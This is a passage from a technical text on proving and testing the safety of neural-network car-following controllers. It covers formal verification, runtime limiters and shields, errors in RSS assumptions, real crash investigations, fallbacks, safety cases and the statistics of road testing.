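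Reachability tools performed poorly on the same problem. Teuber and colleagues tested four of them on 0.009% of the states, with several settings for each. Only NNV produced a result, taking 711 s to prove that the car is safe for 0.1 s. NCubeV took 124 s to check the whole range of states over an unlimited driving time, because it had to analyse only the network, not the car's motion.

They also tried to use NNV to prove that the car never leaves the invariant. NNV can't represent the invariant's curved edge, so they had to leave out a strip of states next to it, where mistakes are most likely. With one choice of settings, even the original, unsafe network passed this check.

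Verification is limited mainly by the size of the network. By 2024, the largest networks that Teuber and colleagues had verified were aircraft collision-avoidance controllers with 270 ReLU units, and each took between 17 minutes and 5.5 hours to verify. A vehicle-following controller with two layers of 256 units has nearly twice as many, and in the worst case the running time doubles with every added unit.

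### A lead vehicle that may brake at any time

In the later study *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), Prebet, Teuber and Platzer drop the assumption of constant speed. They prove safety on a single lane when the other car may accelerate or brake at any moment, within fixed limits. The ego vehicle's controller must act at least every T seconds, but the intervals may vary. The proof relies only on a guaranteed minimum of braking, though the brakes may deliver more.

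An acceleration a is safe if the ego vehicle could apply it for T seconds, then brake at the guaranteed rate b, and still stop behind a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can. Written as a stopping distance, their condition for a car that is still moving after T seconds is

v·T + ½·a·T² + (v + a·T)² / (2b) < gap + v_lead² / (2·b_lead)

This condition is the RSS minimum distance with T as the response time, except that it uses the acceleration the controller is about to demand instead of a fixed worst-case acceleration during that time. Like RSS, the proof requires that the ego vehicle's assumed braking be no stronger than the lead vehicle's. Acceleration in the model changes instantly, so a real car would need extra distance for its brake lag.

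Prebet and colleagues separately prove the reverse case, in which a car approaches from behind and the ego vehicle must speed up. RSS deliberately leaves out this duty.

Prebet and colleagues applied the condition to networks that drive in highway-env, an open-source traffic simulator. Each network chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. The researchers used the condition both to check the networks in advance and to correct them as they drove.

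| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Simulator's default traffic | More emergency braking by other cars |
| Unsafe regions found | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time for the check | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Crashes simulated from these regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes simulated from these regions, lead vehicle brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The researchers deliberately started these drives in states where the network makes a mistake, so the crash counts are not crash rates. The counts don't show that the second network is worse either, because its check also covered traffic with up to five cars.

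In random tests, a car controlled by the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 drives behind a lead vehicle that braked hard, although braking from the start would have prevented every crash. Prebet and colleagues then added a monitor that replaces any unsafe choice with braking. They also tested a shield, which selects the permitted action that the network rates highest. The car did not crash in any of the 1,000 drives with the monitor or the 1,000 with the shield. Both raised the average reward from 5.4 to 16.5, but the car held its speed only with the shield, in about 6% of steps.

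The second network better illustrates the value of formal checks. It had only two layers of 16 units, and Prebet and colleagues trained it with other cars that had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each control step. It completed 1,000 random test drives behind a braking lead vehicle without a crash. Those results alone show only that it probably crashes in fewer than 0.3% of such drives. The formal check found more than 11,000 unsafe regions, and thousands of simulated drives that started in them ended in a crash.

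### When the simulator and the proof disagree

A proof applies to a car that behaves like its model, and highway-env differed from the written specification behind the proof in several ways:

- In the networks supplied with the case study, "brake" meant lowering a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to this command by accelerating towards 15 m/s. Prebet and colleagues had to train new networks whose commands set the acceleration directly.
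- The specification allows the ego vehicle's braking to vary in strength, but the simulated brakes always worked at full strength.
- The other cars rarely braked hard, so a network had little opportunity to learn how to respond.
- Some simulated speeds were outside the range that the specification permits. The shield would have switched itself off in these states, so the researchers widened its speed limits.

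The simulator's time steps caused another discrepancy. In 181 of the second network's crashes in default traffic, and in 40 of those behind a hard-braking lead vehicle, the ego vehicle would have crashed even if it had braked fully from the start, which the proof rules out. The simulator holds the speed constant within each step, so a braking car travels slightly too far. A car stopping from 30 m/s goes about 1.5 m too far at ten steps per second, but only 0.15 m at 100. With finer steps, the crashes under full braking disappeared, but almost all of the network's own crashes remained.

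Prebet and colleagues treated the specification as correct and the simulator as wrong, and concluded that highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They concede that it isn't always clear which of the two is wrong. For a production car, engineers would have to compare both with measurements of the real vehicle.

### A steering filter that works with any controller

A limiter can also come with a proof that holds for every network placed before it. In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) designed one for steering around a fixed obstacle. It passes on the controller's steering angle if that angle is safe and otherwise replaces it with a safe one. The limiter is itself a small ReLU network, but they constructed it from the safety condition instead of training it.

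The condition is a control barrier function based on the distance to the obstacle and the direction in which the car is pointing. In the experiments, the car must always stay at least 4 m from the obstacle. The function requires 7.7 m if the car is pointing straight at the obstacle, 4.7 m if it is driving past side-on, and only the 4 m minimum if it is pointing directly away.

Ferlez and colleagues then prove that, for every direction, at least one available steering angle satisfies the condition. The safe angles form an interval, and the filter clips the requested angle to a slightly narrower interval. The proof assumes a known top speed and uses the kinematic bicycle model, a simplified car with two wheels and steering that responds instantly.

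The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator with a more detailed vehicle model, and pedestrians who stood still. Each row represents one trained network and 200 drives with each setting:

| Training | Drives with a hit, filter off | Drives with a hit, filter on |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Obstacles, no filter | 8.5% | 0 |
| Obstacles and filter | 44% | 0 |

The remaining 0.5% is a single hit, which Ferlez and colleagues attribute to differences between the bicycle model and CARLA's car. Without the filter, the network that had trained with it was five times as likely to hit a pedestrian as the network that had trained without it. It had apparently learned to rely on the filter's corrections, the opposite of what Kuutti and colleagues found for their safety cages.

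The filter guarantees only that the car won't hit the obstacle. After training, the network with the filter hit the kerb in 30% of drives, compared with 8% for the network without it, because steering away from a pedestrian often meant steering towards the edge of the road. Likewise, a proof that a following controller never hits the car in front does not rule out needless hard braking.

### Checking the network or limiting its output

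Engineers can use the same condition derived by ModelPlex to check a network in advance or to correct its commands on the road. A check in advance has to succeed for every state and be repeated after each retraining, and the network must be small enough to analyse. If the network passes, the car can drive without corrections, which is most useful where no simple fallback exists.

A limiter needs only one proof, which holds for any network. Brosowsky's controller already has a proof that covers unlimited time, so reachability analysis of the network would add nothing to the collision guarantee. The drawbacks are that the car has to calculate the interval correctly at every step and that a poor network may need constant correction.

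The limiter is the more practical choice for car following, because braking is a simple fallback and calculating the interval takes little computation. None of the networks in these studies passed a check that car following stays safe indefinitely at the first attempt. The one that came closest after retraining only had to follow a car that never braked.

The two approaches also work together. A check in advance shows the states in which the network would break the limit. Engineers can retrain the network on those states to reduce the number of corrections, and the limiter corrects any unsafe commands that remain. But if both use the same vehicle model, a mistake in that model affects both. For example, if the model assumes the brakes deliver 7 m/s² and they actually deliver 5, both the check and the limiter will pass unsafe commands.

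## What happens when the limit's assumptions are wrong

A limiter calculates c_max from the measured distance to the lead vehicle and the measured speeds of both cars. It uses fixed values for how hard the ego vehicle can brake, how soon its brakes respond, and how hard the lead vehicle might brake. The car must also have picked the right vehicle to follow. If any of this is wrong, the limiter may permit a dangerous command or force needless braking.

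### How much each error matters

With Brosowsky's parameters and both vehicles at 30 m/s, the limiter commands full braking once the gap shrinks to 30 m. The table shows what happens when the limiter keeps those parameters but one assumption or measurement is wrong. The lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can as soon as the limiter first commands full braking. As in the RSS calculation, the ego vehicle accelerates at 3 m/s² until its brakes respond.

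| Error | True gap when full braking is demanded | Gap the car needs | Closing speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 m | 30 m | No crash |
| Ego vehicle can brake at only 5 m/s², not 7 | 30 m | 58 m | 51 km/h |
| Response time is 1 s, not 0.5 s | 30 m | 53 m | 47 km/h |
| Lead vehicle brakes at 10 m/s², not 8 | 30 m | 41 m | 45 km/h |
| Measured distance is 5 m too long | 25 m | 30 m | 30 km/h |
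| Ego vehicle's measured speed is 1 m/s too low | 25.1 m | 30 m | 30 km/h |
| Lead vehicle's measured speed is 1 m/s too high | 26.2 m | 30 m | 26 km/h |

Even a small shortfall in the room to stop leads to a fairly fast crash, because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of its stopping distance. A car braking at 7 m/s² is still doing 26 km/h when it is 3.8 m short of its stopping point.

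Wet roads, worn tyres and overheated brakes reduce braking. The response time grows if the computer is slow to process the radar data, or if the radar briefly loses the lead vehicle. Losing the lead vehicle for half a second just as it starts to brake has the same effect as a response time of 1 s.

The effect of a speed error depends on the sensor. Radar measures the relative speed directly, and the car adds its own speed to get the lead vehicle's. If the car's own speed reading is 1 m/s too low, both speeds are too low and the errors largely cancel. The minimum distance is then 1.2 m too short, whereas it would be 4.9 m too short if the errors didn't cancel. A camera usually has to work out the relative speed from changes in distance, so an error of 0.5 m in the change measured over half a second becomes an error of 1 m/s in the relative speed.

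Errors also combine. A car that can brake at only 5 m/s² and takes 1 s to respond needs 84 m.

At the target time gap of 2 s, the cars are 60 m apart. If the following car braked fully as soon as the lead vehicle did, this gap would leave room for either weak brakes or a slow response, but not both. However, the limiter requires full braking only after roughly a second, when the gap has shrunk to the calculated minimum. Until then, the car relies largely on the network to react well.

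### Why the worst case is hard to choose

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, argue that guarding against these errors with pessimistic parameters soon leads to following distances nobody would accept. They calculated the RSS minimum for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h). If the ego vehicle can brake at 0.6 g or more, where g is gravitational acceleration, and the lead vehicle at no more than 1 g, the minimum is 40.5 m. If the ego vehicle may be on ice and able to brake at only 0.05 g, the minimum is 695 m. A single set of parameters that covers both cases would keep cars 695 m apart even on a dry road.

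Slopes and bends can also increase the minimum gap. On a 10% slope, gravity reduces a descending car's braking by about 1 m/s² and increases a climbing car's by the same amount. If the ego vehicle is driving down into a valley while the lead vehicle is climbing out, the minimum gap at 30 m/s rises from 30 to 48 m. At the same speed, a bend with a radius of 300 m uses 3 m/s² of the tyres' grip. If the tyres can deliver 7 m/s² in total, 6.3 m/s² is left for braking, and the minimum gap is 38 m when the lead vehicle has already reached the straight.

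The lead vehicle's braking ability is even harder to know. Koopman and colleagues note that better tyres, upgraded brakes and even a driver's strong leg can make a car brake harder, and that some cars on public roads can probably brake at more than 1 g. The road surface under the two cars can also differ. In snow, the lead vehicle may brake hard on a cleared track while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, is on ice.

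They propose dividing the operational design domain into many small segments, called micro-ODDs. Each has its own bounds on friction, slope and braking, and the RSS proof applies within it. The car switches segments as conditions change. For example, it might adopt the parameters for ice before it reaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. It might also apply its brakes occasionally to check that they still work as expected. The researchers also extended the RSS formula to segments where the lead vehicle may have weaker brakes than the car following it.

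The proof now depends on the car being in the right segment, and that remains uncertain. Koopman and colleagues prefer this uncertainty to using probabilities in the RSS formula, because adding probabilities would lose much of the benefit of a proof. They left the mathematics of choosing a segment for later work.

Intel, which then owned Mobileye, supported the study and employed Weast, so this criticism came from people who wanted RSS to succeed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who proposed RSS, had already conceded part of it. They dismissed as "Utopia" the idea that an automated car could share the road with human drivers and never be in an accident. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* adds that no method can ensure future safety without assumptions about other vehicles.

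The engineering association IEEE made this position a standard, IEEE 2846, in 2022. Weast chaired the working group for more than two years, according to IEEE's status report of June 2022. The standard requires developers to consider "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE (2022) defines as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. For car following, this means assuming a maximum deceleration for the lead vehicle. IEEE 2846 includes this limit but doesn't set its value, and a separate recommended practice from 2024 describes how to choose one. IEEE cites a German rule that lets developers assume at most 10 m/s². With that value, Brosowsky's minimum at 30 m/s would be 41 m, and the shortest gap the car could hold steadily would be 59 m, just under its 2 s target.

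IEEE 2846 therefore addresses only part of the criticism. It gives developers a defensible way to decide what to expect of other drivers, but no way to determine how well their own car will brake on a wet downhill bend. According to IEEE's working group page, the standard also doesn't cover perception errors or guarantee overall safety.

### When the car doesn't see the vehicle ahead

If the car fails to detect the vehicle ahead, the system has no gap from which to calculate a following limit. It switches to cruise mode and c_max rises to its cap, so the limiter lets the car accelerate towards that vehicle.

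NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes such failures in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. The investigation covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. Tesla's records showed further crashes in which the system lost track of a lead vehicle or never detected it. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise that its cameras were impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. A limiter that used the same cameras would not have helped. Tesla has since developed a software update that detects impaired vision, and estimates that it might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 and was still requesting information in a July letter to Tesla.

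A car can also detect a vehicle and ignore it. In two crashes in 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not brake for vehicles that its sensors have never seen moving. Ford chose this because a sensor can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts the threshold at 62 mph rather than 65. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that both drivers had stopped paying attention, and that alcohol had impaired one of them.

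In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the combined radar and camera system registered the stopped car 0.4 s before impact, but with too little confidence to trigger emergency braking. The approaching vehicle was travelling at 72 mph, so it was then about 13 m from the stopped car. With Brosowsky's parameters, the minimum distance from a stationary vehicle at that speed is 98 m, so a limiter would have needed a reliable detection 3 s before impact.

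One precaution is to assume that a stopped vehicle is always at the edge of the sensors' reliable range. If the car can confirm a stationary vehicle only within 60 m, Brosowsky's formula allows a speed of at most 24.3 m/s (87 km/h). The NTSB similarly asked for federal guidelines on maximum speeds that reflect what a driver assistance system can do. A second, independent sensor also helps.

Automatic emergency braking offers limited backup at motorway speeds. A US standard from 2024 will require new cars to avoid stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, but only to apply the brakes between 62 and 90 mph. The original deadline was September 2029, and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a move to postpone it.

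Finally, the car may follow the wrong vehicle. In a bend, it might select a faster car in the next lane, which makes c_max too high, or a slower truck there, which makes it brake unnecessarily. Ford told the NTSB that such mistakes become more likely at long range.

### Cut-ins and cut-outs

The RSS proof assumes that the ego vehicle starts with a safe gap, but another driver can suddenly remove that gap by cutting in. If a car cuts in 15 m ahead while both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s, the ego vehicle needs about 0.7 s of full braking to restore a safe gap.

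Until then, the ego vehicle depends on the other driver not braking hard. If the car that cuts in brakes at 8 m/s² immediately and the ego vehicle takes 0.5 s to respond, they collide at a closing speed of 24 km/h, and no limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration could prevent it.

A slower car leaves less room for error. If it cuts in 15 m ahead at 20 m/s and keeps that speed, the ego vehicle closes 5 m of the gap while its brakes respond and another 7.1 m while it slows to 20 m/s. That leaves about 3 m.

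The controller could gain time by treating a car as the lead vehicle as soon as it starts to move sideways. The cut-in rule in UN Regulation No. 157 applies when this movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s, about as long as the ego vehicle needs to restore a safe gap in the first example. But drivers often drift towards a lane marking without crossing it, so the ego vehicle would often brake unnecessarily.

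In a cut-out, the lead vehicle swerves out of the lane and reveals a much slower or stopped vehicle. Brosowsky's limiter lets the following car drive steadily at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a gap of 48 m. If the lead vehicle swerves 20 m before a stopped car, the following car has 68 m left. It travels 15 m before its brakes respond and hits the stopped car at 45 km/h. Even Euro NCAP's 2024 cut-out tests do not cover this case. According to the NTSB, the test car drives at no more than 90 km/h and the revealed vehicle is moving.

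Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that other drivers can put an automated car in a position where it can't avoid a crash. They write that a car forbidden from entering such positions would have to stay in the parking lot.

### Allowing for uncertain measurements

The simplest way to allow for measurement errors is to assume the worst values that the measurements permit. Suppose the distance is accurate to within 1 m and the lead vehicle's speed to within 1 m/s. The limiter subtracts both amounts before it calculates c_max. With both cars measured at 30 m/s, it commands full braking at a measured gap of 34.7 m instead of 30 m. If the sensors estimate their own accuracy, the margin can be larger in fog than in clear weather.

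Perceptual uncertainty-aware RSS (PURSS) identifies the commands that a perception error would wrongly permit. As *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains, engineers calculate one set of permitted actions from what the car perceives and another from an accurate reference. Any action that appears only in the first set is a potential danger. For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and are 35 m apart, but the sensor reports 40 m. The limiter sets c_max to −1.76 m/s² instead of −3.30 m/s² and wrongly permits every command between those values. No accurate reference is available on the road, but the limiter can restrict the car to actions that are acceptable in every situation that fits its measurements.

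Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Safety Guard*, use this kind of reasoning for vehicles whose motion a neural network predicts. At each step, their controller:

1. forms a box around the measured state that must contain the true state
2. widens the planned command by the largest error the brakes or steering might add
3. calculates every next state that the network could predict from these ranges
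4. widens the result by the network's largest prediction error
5. chooses a command for which the whole result lies outside the obstacles.

The method was tested in simulations of a robot in a maze and a car avoiding obstacles. For vehicle following, the forbidden region would have to include every gap below the RSS minimum, because looking one step ahead doesn't show whether the car can still stop.

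These methods need a trustworthy bound on the error. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, therefore propose treating perceptual uncertainty as a performance measure and setting safety requirements for it. Koopman and colleagues object that noisy sensors always have some chance of producing a run of wildly wrong readings. A controller must react before it can average enough readings to make the resulting failures as rare as one in a billion hours.

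A margin around the measured distance also doesn't help when the sensors miss a vehicle completely. Engineers have to handle that case separately, for instance with the speed limit described above.

The network can also receive the uncertainty as an input. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) studies this for a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning. Such a network might learn to keep a longer gap when its sensors are unreliable, but only changing the limit would guarantee that gap.

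### Braking for no reason

Wider margins cause more unnecessary braking. If engineers assumed that the ego vehicle could brake at only 5 m/s², the shortest gap it could hold steadily at 30 m/s would be 71 m, or 2.4 s. The vehicle could no longer keep its 2 s target, and other drivers would be more likely to move into the gap and trigger further braking.

A false detection has a more sudden effect. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s on an empty road and its radar falsely detects a stationary object 80 m ahead. The minimum distance from a stationary object at that speed is 86 m, so Brosowsky's limiter makes the car brake fully even if the network correctly outputs zero.

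Drivers call unexpected braking "phantom braking." In June 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year investigation of it in about 695,000 Teslas. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within 1 to 3 s at highway speeds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). NHTSA identified no collisions, and reports fell from 45 in 2024 to 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that closing it did not mean there was no defect.

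These figures correspond to average decelerations of 1.5 to 8.9 m/s². A lower bound of −3.5 m/s² would have reduced the hardest braking but still let a car slow by 20 mph in 2.6 s. To prevent the milder cases, the car has to determine correctly that there is no obstacle.

Complaints about Honda's emergency braking system are more serious. In a 2024 document on the CR-V and Accord, NHTSA counted 1,294 consumer complaints of unnecessary braking, and 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* records a similar, later investigation into the Insight and Passport, with 475 reports. In July 2026, Honda's *Product Update* (2026) attributed unexpected deceleration in some older CR-Vs and Accords to "software programming issues," and Honda provided new software.

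None of these documents attributes the braking to a learned following controller. Honda's fault was in an emergency braking system, and its bulletin doesn't mention machine learning. NHTSA noted that some of the data were consistent with Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, which suggests a perception problem, but it did not say what kind of software set the deceleration. A limiter that used the same false detection would have required the braking in either case.

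The Ford and Tesla cases show opposite risks in choosing how confident a detection must be before the car responds. A car that responds only to high-confidence detections will miss some real vehicles, and one that also responds to low-confidence ones will brake for shadows and bridges. Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, whereas a better sensor can reduce both.

### Choosing a fallback

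When the car finds that its limit or measurements may be wrong, it needs another action.

| Fallback | When it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clip the command | The network is wrong but the measurements are right | A wrong measurement gives a wrong bound |
| Switch to a simple backup controller | Same as for clipping | It may rely on the same faulty sensor |
| Hand over to the driver | The driver is alert and has time to react | A distracted driver does nothing |
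| Slow down gently in the lane | The lead vehicle doesn't brake hard | Braking is too weak in an emergency |
| Brake to a stop in the lane | Traffic behind has time to react | The car becomes a stationary obstacle |
| Pull over and stop | Steering and side sensors work, and there is space | The manoeuvre itself can cause a crash |

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes using a backup controller with RSS. When the gap falls below the minimum, a decision module gives control to the backup, which carries out the proper response. The main controller regains control only once the gap exceeds the minimum by a clear margin. Without that margin, control could switch back and forth between the two controllers when the gap is around 30 m.

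A supervising driver is a weak fallback when time is short. In the first Ford crash, in San Antonio, the system warned the driver 29 s and 8 s before impact that he was looking away from the road. He looked ahead for only about 1 s of the last 5 s and never braked.

If the car's distance sensor fails, the car can't calculate how hard to brake. Suppose this happens at 30 m/s with a gap of 60 m, just as the lead vehicle begins to brake at 8 m/s². If the car responds after 0.5 s and slows at 2 m/s², it hits the stopped lead vehicle at 80 km/h. To avoid the crash, it would have to brake at 4.4 m/s² or harder. Braking that hard at every sensor fault would repeatedly endanger the traffic behind, even though the lead vehicle will rarely brake just as the sensor fails. One compromise is to store the lead vehicle's last known position and speed, and brake more firmly if that vehicle was already slowing.

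Koopman and colleagues expect a car that has left its operational design domain to stop in most cases. Stopping is sensible on a slow street but dangerous in a motorway lane, where the next driver may not see the car in time. Both Ford crashes involved vehicles stopped in a lane, and those killed included the driver of the stopped vehicle in San Antonio. Stopping on the shoulder is usually safer, but a following controller can't steer, so the car needs a separate system that can change lanes and find a place to stop.

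## The evidence needed before and after release

Before selling a car with a following controller whose output is limited, a manufacturer has to show that the limit works in the real vehicle and that its assumptions hold on real roads. Proofs and tests supply part of the evidence, but some of it only becomes available once thousands of customers are driving the car. A safety case combines the evidence in one argument. For each claim, engineers should write down in advance which finding would defeat it, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards.

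### A safety case in five claims

Suppose the manufacturer wants to claim that the controller does not cause rear-end collisions on motorways at up to 130 km/h, in dry or wet weather above freezing, and otherwise drives acceptably. A compact case for Brosowsky's limiter could have five parts:

| Claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The bounds are correctly derived | A computer-checked proof, and a second team's separate calculation of c_max for many states | A state in which the formula permits a command that makes a crash unavoidable |
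| 2. The limiter enforces the bounds in time | Code review, tests around every threshold, the longest running time on the real processor, and deliberate faults | One command outside the safe interval, or one late command that does not trigger the fallback |
| 3. The assumptions hold in the operational design domain | Braking tests, measured sensor errors, and data on how hard other vehicles brake | A permitted road surface on which the car cannot brake at 7 m/s² |
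| 4. The remaining behaviour is acceptable | Track tests, road tests and fleet records, compared with limits set beforehand | Needless hard braking more often than the limit allows |
| 5. The manufacturer controls changes | A record that links every software version and parameter to its test results | A customer's car with a combination that nobody tested |

The proof for claim 1 has to include the brake lag and state the conditions under which it holds. If an engineer adapts the limiter to a sports car and raises b_ego to 9 m/s², above the 8 m/s² assumed for the lead vehicle, the proof no longer applies.

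Claim 2 needs a deadline in milliseconds. In Brosowsky's design, the control step and the brake lag take 0.4 s of the 0.5 s response time. If the radar takes 0.05 s to process its data and the brakes need 0.03 s before pressure starts to rise, the limiter has 0.02 s to calculate the interval and send the command. A search that halves the range 14 times takes the same number of steps in every state, so its longest running time is easy to establish.

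Claim 3 is the hardest to support. A car with worn tyres may well fail to reach 7 m/s² on a wet road. Claims 1 and 2 would still be true, but they would no longer be enough to rule out a crash. The manufacturer can assume weaker braking, reduce the maximum speed in rain, or exclude wet roads from the domain, but each option makes the product less attractive.

### What each kind of test adds

Simulation can cover far more situations than physical tests. Ten values each for the gap, the two speeds, the lead vehicle's braking and the tyre grip give 100,000 combinations. At 10 s per run, that is 278 hours of simulated driving, which a group of computers can finish quickly. At five minutes per run, a test track would need almost a year of continuous testing. But a simulator includes only the effects its developers put into it. If the simulated brakes always deliver 7 m/s², the runs will never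 reveal that a real car can't brake that hard.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the car's real control unit to a simulator that supplies artificial radar and speed signals. It can reveal a late command, a lost message or a number that overflows on the production chip. Engineers can also cut the power or corrupt a stored network weight at the most dangerous moment of a simulated drive, without risk to anyone.

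On a track, the tyres, brakes and radar are real too. A soft dummy vehicle on a moving platform can brake hard or cut in, and engineers can compare the distances the car measures with an accurate reference. Each run takes time, so the track is best for measuring quantities assumed in the simulator and checking a few simulated results against reality.

Road tests add situations that nobody thought of, such as spray from a truck, an overhead sign after a crest, or an unusual trailer that the radar barely detects. They are the best way to find needless braking. They test emergency braking poorly, because a lead vehicle rarely brakes fully and engineers can't ask other drivers to do it.

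### Five tests for following

A few tests can check the main assumptions. The numbers below use Brosowsky's parameters, and a manufacturer would also test other speeds and gaps.

| Test | Set-up | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Full lead braking | Both cars at 30 m/s, 48 m apart. The lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² to a stop | No contact |
| Close cut-in | Ego vehicle at 30 m/s. A car doing 20 m/s moves in 12 m ahead and keeps its speed | No contact |
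| Stop-and-go | The lead vehicle accelerates to 10 m/s and brakes to a stop at 2 m/s², ten times | No contact, no emergency braking, and no larger speed swings than the lead vehicle's |
| Wet road | Full braking from 30 m/s on a wet track with tyres at the legal wear limit, then the first test again | Braking at least as strong as the limiter assumes, and no contact |
| Sensor dropout | Both cars at 30 m/s, 60 m apart. The distance data stop for 0.5 s as the lead vehicle starts to brake at 8 m/s² | The car detects the loss within one control step, does not switch to cruise mode, and avoids contact |

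In the first test, engineers should replace the network's command with c_max at every step, because a good network would start braking early and might hide a fault in the limiter. They can then repeat the test with the real network to see how the complete car behaves.

The 12 m gap in the cut-in test is close to the 11.8 m threshold that the original text of UN Regulation No. 157 sets for this closing speed. With the brake lag of Brosowsky's simulated car, the gap shrinks by 10.8 m, which leaves 1.2 m. Another 0.1 s of delay would leave only 0.2 m, so the test is sensitive to small delays. A second version should have a car move in 24 m ahead at the same speed, to measure how harshly the limiter brakes when there is little danger.

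If the car can brake at only 5.5 m/s² on the wet track, the RSS minimum distance at 30 m/s rises from 30 to 49 m, and the engineers have to change the parameter before they repeat the test. The dropout test should also include a permanent loss of data, where the fallback has to bring the car to a safe state without the sensor.

### How far a car must drive without an incident

A clean test record limits how high the true incident rate can plausibly be. Suppose incidents occur independently at an average rate r per kilometre. The probability of driving D kilometres without one is

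P(no incident) = e^(−r·D)

If incidents occur at an average rate of r per kilometre, the probability of driving D kilometres without one is e^(−r·D). If a car drives that distance without an incident and this probability is below 5%, engineers can rule out the rate r at 95% confidence. The probability equals 5% when r·D = ln 20 ≈ 3. To show that incidents happen less than once per million kilometres, a car has to drive about 3 million km without one. If one incident occurs, the required total distance rises to about 4.7 million km.

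Each of Brosowsky's output-limited networks completed 100 test drives without a crash. If the drives are independent and the probability of a crash on each is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that to 0.05 gives p = 2.95%, so these drives alone show only, with 95% confidence, that a network crashes in fewer than about 3% of drives. As each drive lasts up to five minutes, that still allows a crash roughly every 2.8 hours.

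Six networks of the same version completed 600 drives without a crash, which puts an upper bound of 0.5% on their average crash rate. One of the six could still have a rate of almost 3% if the other five had a rate of zero. The pooled figure is even weaker evidence about a seventh network, trained from new starting weights. Although none of the six crashed, up to 39% of newly trained networks could crash in the same test.

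In Brosowsky's simulator, the proof rules out a crash, so the statistical bound matters only where the proof's assumptions are uncertain. The bound also applies only to traffic like that in the test. For example, Kuutti and colleagues' imitation network drove for 10 hours without crashing, but then crashed in 19% of drives behind a lead vehicle trained to cause crashes.

The same rule helps in planning track tests. Twenty runs without a failure put an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, and lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 such runs.

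The distances become impractical for fatal crashes. NHTSA's early estimate for 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on US roads. A manufacturer would need about 250 million miles (400 million km) without a death to show at 95% confidence that a car does no worse. A hundred cars averaging 60 km/h day and night would take almost eight years to drive that far, and their software would have to stay the same throughout.

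Even that distance would be too short for a following controller, because many deaths don't involve following. If a tenth of them resulted from hitting the vehicle ahead, the required distance would be 2.5 billion miles. The national average is also an easy target, since it includes drunk drivers and old cars. Road tests before release therefore can't establish a low fatality rate alone. The manufacturer has to combine them with the proof, the track measurements, and data on events that are more frequent than deaths and give earlier warning.

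### What to record in service

Customers cover distances that no test fleet can match. For every 1,000 km, the manufacturer should record at least:

- how often the limiter changed the network's command, by how much, and for how long
- how often the car entered emergency braking mode, and how hard it braked
- near misses, for instance a gap below the RSS minimum distance or a situation that required more than 5 m/s² of braking
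- needless braking, which engineers identify by checking the recorded sensor data for a real obstacle.

These events are common enough that a change in their rate shows up quickly. A thousand cars that each drive 50 km a day cover 1.5 million km in a month. If needless hard braking occurs once per 10,000 km, the fleet has about 150 cases, and a doubling after an update would be obvious. At the US road death rate, about 0.01 deaths would be expected over the same distance, too few to show such a change.

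A low rate of limiter interventions can have causes other than good driving by the network. If the radar overestimates every distance by 5 m, c_max rises, so the limiter intervenes less even though the danger is greater. A broken limiter never intervenes. The cars may also have encountered little difficult traffic, or their drivers may have braked before the limiter had to. With a guard layer, there are no interventions to count, because the network's command never leaves the safe interval. Engineers can instead record how close the command is to c_max and how often emergency braking is the only command allowed.

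To tell these causes apart, engineers can count interventions per cut-in and per hard-braking lead vehicle instead of per kilometre. They can send the limiter known faulty commands in test cars and check that it corrects every one. They can also recalculate c_max offline, using sensor data from before and after the event to estimate the distance more accurately. If the recalculated bound is often lower than the one the car used, the low intervention rate was a sign that the limit was too loose.

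### What retraining invalidates

A limiter makes a retrained network easier to check, because the proof for the limiter's bounds holds for any network weights. However, most of the earlier evidence about how the network drives within those bounds no longer applies after retraining.

| Change | Evidence that still holds | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New network weights | Derivation of the bounds, braking measurements, sensor errors | Stop-and-go, comfort, needless braking, any formal check of the network, and a short run of the other tests |
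| New radar or perception software | Derivation of the bounds, braking measurements | Sensor errors, timing, cut-in, dropout, needless braking |
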